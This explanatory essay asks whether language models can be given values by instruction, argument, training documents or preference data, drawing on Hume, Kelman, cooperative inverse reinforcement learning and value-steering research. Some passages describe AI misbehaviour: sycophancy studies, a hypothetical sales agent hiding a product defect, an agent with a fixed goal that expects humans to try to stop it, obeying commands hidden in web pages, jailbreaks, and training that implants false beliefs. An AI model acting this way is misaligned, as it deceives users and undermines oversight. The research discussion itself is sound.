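# Conveying values to AI systems by instruction, argument and stated preferences

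## What it means for an AI system to be given a value

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with an interface around them. The companies that build them want them to have skills and also values, such as honesty or putting a customer's safety ahead of a sale. A value here is a standing tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations. People try to convey values to these systems largely in words. They tell a model what to value, argue with it, write out reasons in the texts it trains on, and report which of its answers they prefer. Models often respond with fluent agreement, so researchers need a way to tell whether a model holds a value or only agrees with it in words.

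The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the wider problem into a technical part, how to build a system that reliably acts on given values, and a normative part, which values those should be and who may choose them. He also warns that the word "value" can refer to several targets. A system might follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that the person's choices reveal, or the person's interests. These can easily differ. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally rather than as he intended. An agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners circled endlessly and never finished the race.

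### How developers build a language model

A model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a group of experts, explains that engineers do not write a model's rules by hand, as they do for ordinary software, and that the model instead picks up patterns from examples. A developer who wants an honest model therefore cannot write honesty into it directly, and has to find texts or instructions that make it tend to be honest.

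Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a sermon or a sales pitch equally well and has no settled role as an assistant. Midtraining continues with a much smaller body of selected text. Fine-tuning uses a still smaller set, often examples of the behaviour the developer wants, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

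Most developers publish little about how they divide training among its stages. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for every stage of training two open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and midtraining used 100 billion, under 2 per cent as much. Training the larger model took about 56 days, including nine for fine-tuning and everything after it. The institute used midtraining to improve the models' skills in code, mathematics and question answering, but a developer can use the same stage to train a model on documents about the values it intends the model to have.

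*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeated most of the later stages of the Olmo 3 training recipe, reports fine-tuning on 2.1 million demonstrations, then on 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A large share of the demonstrations are mathematics, logic puzzles and general chat, so any demonstrations of a value would join a set in which many examples teach something else.

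### What a conversation changes

While people use a trained model, its weights stay fixed. The model computes each reply from those weights and its context, which is all the text it has been given (instructions, documents and the conversation so far). Suppose a user spends an hour persuading a chatbot that eating meat is wrong, and the chatbot agrees more and more eloquently. The same weights produce the first reply and the last. Only the context has grown, and a new conversation starts without the added text.

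Some products keep notes on past conversations and insert them into later ones, so a view can seem to last because the software restates it each time. Developers also sometimes collect conversations and train on them. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, for example, included about 300,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot. Conversations used this way do affect a model's weights, but the model is a later one, and the effect occurs because someone chose to include them in its training.

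Instructions and arguments convey a value through the model's context alone and leave its weights unchanged. An instruction usually appears in the system prompt, the text that whoever deploys the model places at the start of the context. An argument appears in the conversation, or in the prompt if a researcher writes it there.

Explanations in training texts do change the weights. A developer may start from a constitution, or model specification, a document that sets out how its model should behave and, often, why. The developer can then use synthetic document training, in which the model trains on machine-written articles, stories and reports that treat a chosen claim or value as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied this method to false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is about 350°F). They started with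 a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model proposed kinds of documents that might exist there, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each kind, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The method relies on many documents that take the claim for granted in different settings, whereas an instruction would state it once.

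Developers can also change a model's weights by training it to imitate demonstrations of good conduct, or by training it on people's reported preferences. In the second method, people typically compare two answers and pick one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their picks and uses its scores for reinforcement learning. Gabriel's normative question applies here too, because someone must decide who is exemplary or, when the system learns from large numbers of people, whose conduct counts. People can also be mistaken about what is good, so an accurate record of their choices does not settle what a system ought to value.

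The evidence does not support treating everything in a model's weights as a real value and everything in its context as a pretence. Training can leave a habit that appears only in familiar situations, and an instruction can govern everything a model does for as long as it is in force. Philosophers and psychologists have had the same difficulty identifying people's real values, and their vocabulary helps.

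### Accepting a view and believing it

In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter describes a lawyer who thinks, based on the evidence, that her client is guilty. In court she argues from the premise that he is innocent, objects to questions that presuppose his guilt, and plans her witnesses accordingly. Soter adds that she need not accept his innocence outside the trial, and may drop the premise over brunch with friends.

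The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a general account of such cases in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, belief is an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. Acceptance is a voluntary policy of including a proposition among the premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. Cohen asks, for example, whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept.

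Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. He insists that this acceptance is more than supposing or pretending. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent, for example, really does reason from that premise in court.

In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston lists six marks of belief. Someone who believes a claim tends to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so, to believe what seems to follow from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it proves false, and to act as though it were true. Acceptance largely shares all of these except the feeling, though firm belief shows itself with less hesitation. This makes belief and acceptance hard to tell apart in a language model, since there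 is no agreed way to check what, if anything, a model feels. The other five marks can separate them only if the observer looks beyond the setting in which the claim is accepted, for example at how a lawyer behaves outside the courtroom.

Soter describes acceptance as a kind of gate. The lawyer still believes her client is guilty, but she blocks that belief's usual effects on her reasoning and conduct. If a model merely accepts a view, its earlier contrary tendency may likewise remain, and we can check whether it comes back when the context changes.

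Some philosophers dispute that belief and acceptance are two separate attitudes. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, holds that Bratman's acceptance reduces to a combination of simpler elements and is useful only as shorthand. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* treats acceptance as distinct from belief but resting on it, and therefore as a kind of belief. Neither objection matters much here, because the discussion relies only on the difference in pattern between a view tied to one setting and a view that carries over to others.

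Cohen and Bratman write about propositions, but caring about honesty is more than thinking some sentence true. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. To be hot-tempered is to match a cluster of tendencies, such as snapping at small provocations and cooling off slowly, and belief works in much the same way. This account fits values at least as well. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* opens with a parent who sincerely affirms that his children's happiness matters far more than their academic or financial success. If the same parent showed delight only at good marks, many people would hesitate to say he held that value, however sincerely he affirmed it.

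An AI system accepts a view if it goes along with it in a given context, whether or not the view guides its behavior elsewhere. To hold a value, the system must act on it across contexts and keep it when challenged, without anyone having to restate it.

### Compliance and internalization

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied a similar contrast experimentally in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). His retrospective *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) starts with his doctoral research, in which twelve- and thirteen-year-olds heard a message about comic books that went against their opinions and then wrote essays. One group was strongly encouraged to side with the message and assured of a reward for doing so. Its essays agreed with the message most, but questionnaires given before and after showed that the group left freer to choose changed its opinions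 more.

Kelman distinguished three processes. In compliance, a person goes along to win reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the person goes along to maintain a relationship or role that is part of how they see themselves. In internalization, the person adopts the view because it fits values they already have. To test this, he played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but no surveillance, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed opinion change only under surveillance. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it only when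 they had the speaker in mind, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

Kelman inferred what kind of change had taken place from the conditions under which the new behaviour appeared. This method suits AI models well, because researchers can vary a model's context and see when the behaviour appears. They do not need to assume that the model has the motives in his scheme, such as a craving for approval, and it would not be safe to do so.

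The nearest thing to compliance in language models is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of the model's own earlier judgment. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants and a tendency in human preference data to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones. If so, training on people's preferences may teach a model to agree. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied sycophancy and conformity (giving way to a group) in 15 models. They then examined the internal states of three open models and concluded that the two behaviours have a common source there. Sycophancy complicates any attempt to convey a value by argument, because a model that comes round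 to the user's position may have been moved by the reasons or may have a trained habit of agreeing.

### Five tests

The distinction leads to five questions that researchers can ask about any supposed value without making claims about inner experience. Slocum and colleagues combine several of these questions to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact.

One test is whether the view appears in tasks that don't ask about it directly. In the cake example, asking the model for the right oven temperature only checks recall, so the researchers also ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. For a value, the equivalent would be to train a model on texts about honesty and then ask it to draft an advertisement for a product with a known defect. A view can also spread too far. Without ordinary web text in the training mix and a tag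 to mark the synthetic documents, models trained this way brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

To test whether a value survives challenge, a second model can argue against it over several turns, or an instruction can tell the model to reconsider it from first principles. Yielding is a defect only if the model gives way to mere pressure rather than to a good argument. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) draws on social psychology to design separate tasks for conformity that aims at accuracy and conformity that aims at avoiding conflict or gaining acceptance. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eight models, the more capable ones held their moral positions against a two-to-one majority and gave way only when the opposition was unanimous, while the less capable ones gave way almost in proportion to the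 number of opponents. When a trained value withstands debate in a strong model, part of the reason may therefore be that the model is firm in general, so a fair test compares its firmness on that value with its firmness on other matters.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a direct way to test whether a value guides a model's actions as well as its speech. Each of three models receives a description of itself as a compliance-minded office assistant with four non-negotiable principles. A judging prompt rates the strength of the model's stated commitment from 1 to 5. The model then faces a workplace scenario that puts it under pressure to bend the rules, and the experimenters record which option it picks. Because the principles are part of the context, even a perfect match between word and choice could still reflect mere acceptance, just as a lawyer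 can act on her client's innocence without believing in it.

One test is whether a value persists after the prompt is removed. The researcher deletes the instruction or argument, opens a new conversation and checks whether the model still acts on the value. This corresponds to Kelman's third questionnaire, which people answered when the speaker was neither watching nor on their minds. A value that existed only in the context necessarily fails, whatever effect it had while the text was there. A value that training has put into the weights can pass, but it may fail if the behaviour depends on a cue that is missing from the new conversation, such as questions phrased like the training examples or signs that the model is being evaluated, which would be the counterpart of surveillance.

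The last question is whether the model represents the view internally as it does other things it treats as true. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate true statements from false ones, and then check how it classifies an implanted claim. This can reveal when a model repeats a claim but still represents it as false. The method suits facts better than values, because it is not known whether models represent "cruelty is wrong" in the same way as "Paris is in France". If the probe doesn't classify a value as true, that is therefore not clear evidence that the model lacks the value.

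Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs or values. Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends describing a chatbot as playing a role. The model has learned from human writing how different kinds of characters talk, and in conversation it produces the lines of a helpful assistant. Researchers can run all five tests whichever view is right. A model that passed would, on Dennett's view, have about as good a claim to holding the value as anything could. Shanahan would take the results as a measure of how firmly training has fixed the model in one role and how much it takes to make it play another.

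## Whether an argument or instruction can supply a value that is missing

A long tradition in philosophy holds that reasons motivate an agent only if it already cares about something they appeal to. On this view, telling a model what to value and explaining why cannot by itself give it a value it lacks, though the explanation can redirect a motive it already has.

### The Humean argument

David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), gives the classic argument that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Hume held that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes and buy goods, and without some such purpose the arithmetic would not motivate him. Likewise, someone who is indifferent to two things will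 not care that one causes the other.

Hume allowed that argument can remove a desire in two kinds of case. In the first, the desire rests on a mistake about its object, as when someone wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious and stops wanting it once he learns it isn't. In the second, the person has chosen means that won't achieve his end. Where there is no such mistake, Hume thought reason had nothing to correct, even in someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger.

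He also explained why it often seems otherwise. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake their influence for that of reason. People could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot. If a model becomes more careful after a user points out that its advice could hurt someone, the argument may only have directed a concern for safety that training had already produced.

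Bernard Williams refined Hume's view in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from the desires, loyalties and projects they already have, could lead them to do it. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character who hates everything about military life but whose family presses him to join the army because of its military tradition. If nothing in Wingrave's motives could lead him to enlist, Williams thinks it is false that he has a reason to, however strongly his family insists. But Williams counts more than finding means to an end as deliberation. People can imagine vividly what an outcome would be like, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening, and form a desire they didn't have before. Argument can therefore extend someone's motives a long way, provided they already have some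 motive it can build on.

### Minds that no argument moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied a similar idea to AI in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He asks the reader to consider every mind that a trillion bits could specify. There are two to the trillionth power of these, and a claim about all of them is false if even one is an exception. So for any argument, however convincing, there is probably some possible mind that rejects it.

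Yudkowsky describes how to build a mind that rejects a given argument. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to the argument. An engineer could build a near-copy with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little gray man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Nothing in the argument's content can prevent this. Whether an argument compels assent therefore depends on the mind that processes it, which is why Yudkowsky writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments".

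He rejects the idea that every machine contains a reasonable core that could look over the machine's code, find it mistaken and override it. An AI consists of its code, so it cannot decline the code as it might decline advice. Designers could build an AI that reviews its code, but it would judge it by whatever standards they had given it.

The same holds for factual questions. A person who has drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel might estimate a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. Another mind could learn from evidence by the same rule but start from different assumptions about the barrel and arrive at 2/7. Few people would conclude that the barrel's contents are a matter of opinion, and Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that about morality either. His point is that a correct argument can still leave a particular AI unmoved.

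This result is about possible minds, and we can infer little from it about the models that companies train on human writing. Similarly, there could be a person whom no evidence would persuade, but a lawyer need not expect one on a typical jury. Researchers have to find out by experiment how a given model responds to moral argument.

### Whether moral understanding motivates

Immanuel Kant and his followers deny that reason needs a desire to start from. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, accepts Williams's condition that a reason must be able to move a rational person, but argues that it doesn't show what can move such a person. If people can act on a principle because they see that it is valid, that capacity is already part of what they deliberate from. Other philosophers hold that moral understanding includes a motive, so someone who feels no pull to help a screaming child has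 not fully grasped what is wrong with cruelty.

The standard counterexample to the theory that moral understanding requires a motive to act on it is a person who knows what is wrong and does not care. Defenders can answer that such a person uses moral words as others do but does not really understand them. But if understanding requires a motive, then accurate and fluent answers to moral questions no longer show that an AI understands morality, and a developer still has to find out whether the AI has the motive.

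The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a position between these views. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he accepts that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could easily surpass people in ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he leaves its original motivations to its designers, and in his later book *Superintelligence* he treats giving such a system a sense of morality as very difficult. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), counts the belief that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement among the flaws in Bostrom's analysis.

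The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more detailed challenge in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), starting from premises that Bostrom accepts. Programmers can't specify a complex goal completely in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence with a complex goal must therefore learn what the goal is, which leads to a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the system revises its goal to meet some standard, that standard was already its real goal. If it revises its goal for no reason, it has changed without learning anything.

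Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. A coherent agent's beliefs, plans and goals support one another, and he thinks this requirement is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and company over money, and most readers think he has learned something. Even if he always wanted happiness and found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal.

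Coherence alone may not make an agent good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity, which starts from the point that an agent that plans ahead must rely on its future self to carry on its goals. Software can copy and divide itself, so a paperclip-making superintelligence would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that inherits its goals. It would also see itself as the descendant of its designers, so it would interpret its goal in light of theirs, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers have predecessors too, and the lines between one person's goals and another's are also blurred. The system would end up looking for a coherent way to satisfy everyone's goals, which Petersen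 thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is the weakest. An agent can know why its makers gave it a goal without wanting to serve their purpose. In a 2017 research agenda, MIRI observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. Petersen could reply that designers have real intentions and natural selection does not, but people who discover their parents' intentions for them don't always adopt those either. An agent can also make its goals coherent by leaving out other people's goals. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and concedes that the argument fails for a system whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly.

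### What an argument changes in an agent that maximises utility

Decision theory gives the Humean claim a precise form. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent favours it. The agent works out the expected utility of each action *a* by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adding up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

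An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome of an action by its probability P, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. An argument or a piece of evidence can change the probabilities, which should be updated by Bayes' rule. The theory has no corresponding rule by which evidence changes the utilities.

Suppose a sales system assigns a utility of 1 to a completed sale and 0 to anything else. It estimates that hiding a product's defect will lead to a sale with probability 0.6, and admitting it with probability 0.5, so it hides the defect. Someone then persuades it that customers usually notice such omissions and decide not to buy. Its estimate for hiding the defect falls to 0.3, so it admits the defect. If someone argues instead that hiding the defect wrongs the customer, the system may follow every step and even agree,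 but it still hides the defect because its estimates of the probability of a sale haven't changed. Even the first argument makes the system candid only while it believes the customer will notice, so it hides the defect again when it meets a buyer who is unlikely to notice.

### An agent that treats instructions as evidence

Instruction does work if the agent already aims at what the speaker wants and is unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out such a design in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would learn to want coffee from watching its owner drink it, when it ought to want the owner to have coffee. The researchers therefore gave the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward,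 and left it to learn what that reward is.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a human and a robot. At the start, the human observes a parameter θ (theta), which represents what they want, while the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. In every round, both players see the state of the world, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends partly on θ. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the rules of the game don't mention either. The researchers prove that the robot can play its part in an optimal strategy by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

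In one of their examples, the human wants both paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who considered only the first move would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. By making one of each instead, worth 1, the human gives up 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does best by choosing the more informative move.

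An instruction fits into this scheme as another human action that depends on what the human wants. Say that the human wants either A or B, and the robot thinks them equally likely. The human says "B" with probability 0.9 if B is wanted. If A is wanted, the human still says "B" with probability 0.2, perhaps through a slip or poor wording. When the robot hears "B", Bayes' rule gives

P(B wanted | "B") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

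If serving the human's actual goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, pursuing B now has an expected value of 0.82 and pursuing A has 0.18, so the robot pursues B.

If the agent's fixed goal is A instead, it still calculates from the same instruction a 0.82 probability that the human wants B. But it does A, because its utility function doesn't include what the human wants. It may use the information in other ways, such as to predict that the human will try to stop it. More instructions would raise the probability above 0.82 without changing the agent's goal. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, used the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care" for this position in 2013.

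The cooperative robot responds to instructions because its designers gave it the aim of serving the human, so it is not a counterexample to Hume. They could not have conveyed that aim by instruction to an agent that lacked it. The robot's starting assumptions also limit what it can learn. If it gives B a prior probability of zero, the numerator of the fraction is zero, and the probability of B stays at zero however many instructions the robot receives.

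A designer could extend the idea from one person's wishes to morality. An agent that aimed to do what is right but was unsure what that is would treat a moral argument as evidence about its goal. Petersen discusses a proposal of this kind, in which an AI averages over many possible utility functions, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. He notes that someone still has to specify what "right" means here and how evidence should change the probabilities, and that nobody knows how to do that in detail.

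The 2016 analysis finds the best pair of strategies for players who can coordinate perfectly in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such coordination clearly infeasible in reality. Finding that pair also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the human acts perfectly rationally. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

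### Instructions and descriptions

Once an agent wants to serve the speaker, the speaker must decide what to tell it. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compared instructions, which name an action to take, with descriptions, which say how good or bad a feature is. In their example, a guide teaching someone to gather mushrooms can say "pick the spotted red one" or say that blue mushrooms are bad.

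The model has nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch holds three of them, which makes 84 possible patches. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features. A listener who takes an instruction literally picks the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. Each kind appears in only a third of the patches, so the instruction doesn't help in the other two thirds. A listener who hears a description rules out every set of feature values that conflicts with it, then uses the remaining sets to judge the mushrooms in any patch.

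The speaker sees the first patch and knows that the listener will choose from *H* patches in all, counting that one. *H*, the horizon, measures how long the listener must act without further help. The usefulness of an utterance is

U = (1/*H*) × U(present) + (1 − 1/*H*) × U(future),

where U(present) is the reward the listener can expect in the first patch and U(future) is the average over all patches. With a horizon of one, only the first patch counts. With a horizon of four, later patches carry three quarters of the weight.

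Sumers and colleagues simulated horizons from one to ten. Instructions did better at short horizons, where they achieved the highest possible average reward, and descriptions did better at longer ones. A speaker free to use either switched entirely to descriptions as the horizon grew. In one case, the speaker went from recommending the spotted red mushroom to warning against blue ones, and at the longest horizons described green ones, although the first patch contained no green mushrooms. An experiment with human participants confirmed that the model predicted what people say.

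A listener can also learn from the speaker's choice of words. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" usually means that she left a few, since otherwise she would have said "all". Sumers and colleagues built a listener that similarly takes an instruction and works out which values would lead a helpful speaker to give it. This listener can infer the wrong values if it misjudges the speaker, for example by taking advice about one patch as a general lesson. The researchers therefore had it estimate the values together with the speaker's horizon, or how far beyond the current patch the advice was meant to apply.

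The result is a good reason to tell an assistant that will be working alone what matters about its task. It doesn't show that descriptions can make an indifferent agent care, because every listener in the model already wants the mushrooms the speaker values. The listeners also know exactly what the speaker's words refer to, but a description of honesty is much harder to interpret than "blue is bad".

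### Understanding human values and caring about them

With language models, this old argument became a dispute about actual systems. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claimed that these models had weakened one of the worries MIRI's researchers used to raise. In Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man uses a wish-granting machine to save his mother from a burning building. He wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the machine can grant this by hurling her out of it. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he didn't think to mention. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

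Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, didn't usually behave like the machine or the broom. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he acknowledged that a system might understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. But he argued that people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer almost as reliable as an average person's. MIRI had called the task of building a system that could do this the value identification problem, and Barnett collected passages in which its researchers described it as hard. He concluded that they should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

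Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks that making a system predict accurately is straightforward in theory, but that shaping what it prefers is hard. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something that intricate into the system's preferences. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread him, since he had explicitly denied attributing to MIRI the view that AI would fail to understand human values.

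One participant in the discussion restated Barnett's point in terms of program length, saying that a programmer no longer has to write out human values because a short line of code can tell an AI to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. An opponent objected that a line telling the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its train of thought.

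That reply gives good reason to think the advice would be better, but it doesn't explain why the system would follow it. In the example with goals A and B, a better grasp of human speech might raise the probability of hearing "B" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the human wants B, and lower it from 0.2 to 0.01 when the human wants A. The posterior probability of B after hearing "B" would rise to 0.99. The cooperative robot would serve its human better, but the agent with the fixed goal would still do A. Barnett is right that good answers to moral questions remove a real obstacle, and the passages he cites make it hard to maintain that MIRI worried only about motivation, but good answers don't solve the problem of motivation.

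Vojta Kovarik, who broadly sided with MIRI, rejected the assumption that current models don't care about people's preferences. He thought they do, and that the difficulty is making powerful systems care robustly, for example when they pursue a task for a long time. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules) without extra filters. This condition is close to the test of whether a value survives challenge.

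### Whether a language model has a fixed utility function

The agent with the fixed goal A has a utility function because its designer wrote one. Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, and developers cannot simply read its priorities from its weights. In the discussion of Barnett's post, some commenters said that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another commenter asked how they could know this. He suggested that if training reliably makes a model less sycophantic, that is evidence of some control over its motives, whatever those amount to.

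We can always invent a utility function that fits what a model has done. If the model flatters one user and contradicts another, we can say it assigns high utility to flattery in the first conversation and to candour in the second. Such a function doesn't help us predict what the model will do in a third conversation. Describing a model's behaviour in terms of utility is informative only if a fairly small set of stable priorities explains that behaviour across many situations, which may be true of some models, or some values, and not others.

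Part of the Humean argument holds even without a utility function. A model's weights determine how it responds to every context, so an argument can affect it only through dispositions left by training. But these may include a readiness to take up new aims from the text. A system prompt can turn the same model into a patient tutor or a ruthless negotiator, while the agent with goal A would ignore both requests. This makes a language model look more like the cooperative robot. But the robot serves a particular person and weighs each instruction as evidence of what that person wants, whereas a language model may also follow a command hidden in a web page or give in to a user who keeps insisting. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an argument can change a model's aims, and for how long.

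An essay about honesty that fails to persuade an indifferent model in conversation might still make the model more honest if developers use it in training. Training on thousands of such essays changes the model's weights directly, whether or not the model already cares about honesty. This is consistent with Hume, who denied that reasoning alone can create a motive but did not deny that other causes can. Upbringing and habit, for example, change what people want without proving anything to them.

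## Values written in the prompt compared with values learned in training

A developer who wants a chatbot to respect tradition can write that into the system prompt, or can train the model to favour tradition without being told to. The two chatbots might give very similar answers, but if the prompted one favours tradition only because it follows instructions, a more forceful instruction could override that value. Researchers have started to compare the two methods by examining the model's internal activity and the text it produces.

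Naming a value in a prompt changes what a model writes. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a model with 13 billion weights continue 1,000 short dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response, and another also asked that the response align with a named value. Replies were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when an automatic detector found the value. The average over ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the prompt named the value. Self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, but conformity only from 0.44 to 0.54. The detector is unreliable, with an accuracy score of 0.66 out of 1 in its own validation, and it might find a value in a reply just because of the reply's vocabulary.

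### Finding a direction for a value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, examined models' internals to find out whether prompted and unprompted values use the same mechanisms. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

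The researchers collected 26,334 opening questions that real users had asked chatbots. A model answered them with an empty system prompt, and again with a system prompt telling it to prioritise one of the ten values. These prompts came from five templates with 100 wordings each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each answer expressed the value. On a sample of 300, it agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time.

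As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the open model that Han and colleagues studied most closely, the list has 3,584 numbers. They averaged the activations over each answer, then subtracted the average for answers that did not express the value from the average for those that did. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. They calculated one direction for the unprompted answers and another for the prompted ones.

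To check that a direction affects the model's behavior, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answered. On Schwartz's six-point questionnaire in English, steering Qwen2.5-7B with the unprompted directions raised the score for the matching value by 1.86 points on average, compared with 2.44 for the prompted directions.

The method has a weakness, because answers that express a value often respond to different questions from answers that don't. In the example for achievement, the answer that expresses it advises a user who wants a higher salary, while the other responds to a user who wants to stop measuring self-worth by productivity. The unprompted direction may therefore partly reflect what a conversation is about. Averaging over thousands of questions removes random noise but not a consistent link between a value and its usual topics.

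### Removing the overlap

For the same value, the prompted and unprompted directions point partly the same way. To see what each adds, Han and colleagues removed from one direction whatever lies along the other. If **u** is the unprompted direction and **p** the prompted one, what remains of **u** is

**u**⊥ = **u** − [(**u** · **p**) / (**p** · **p**)] **p**

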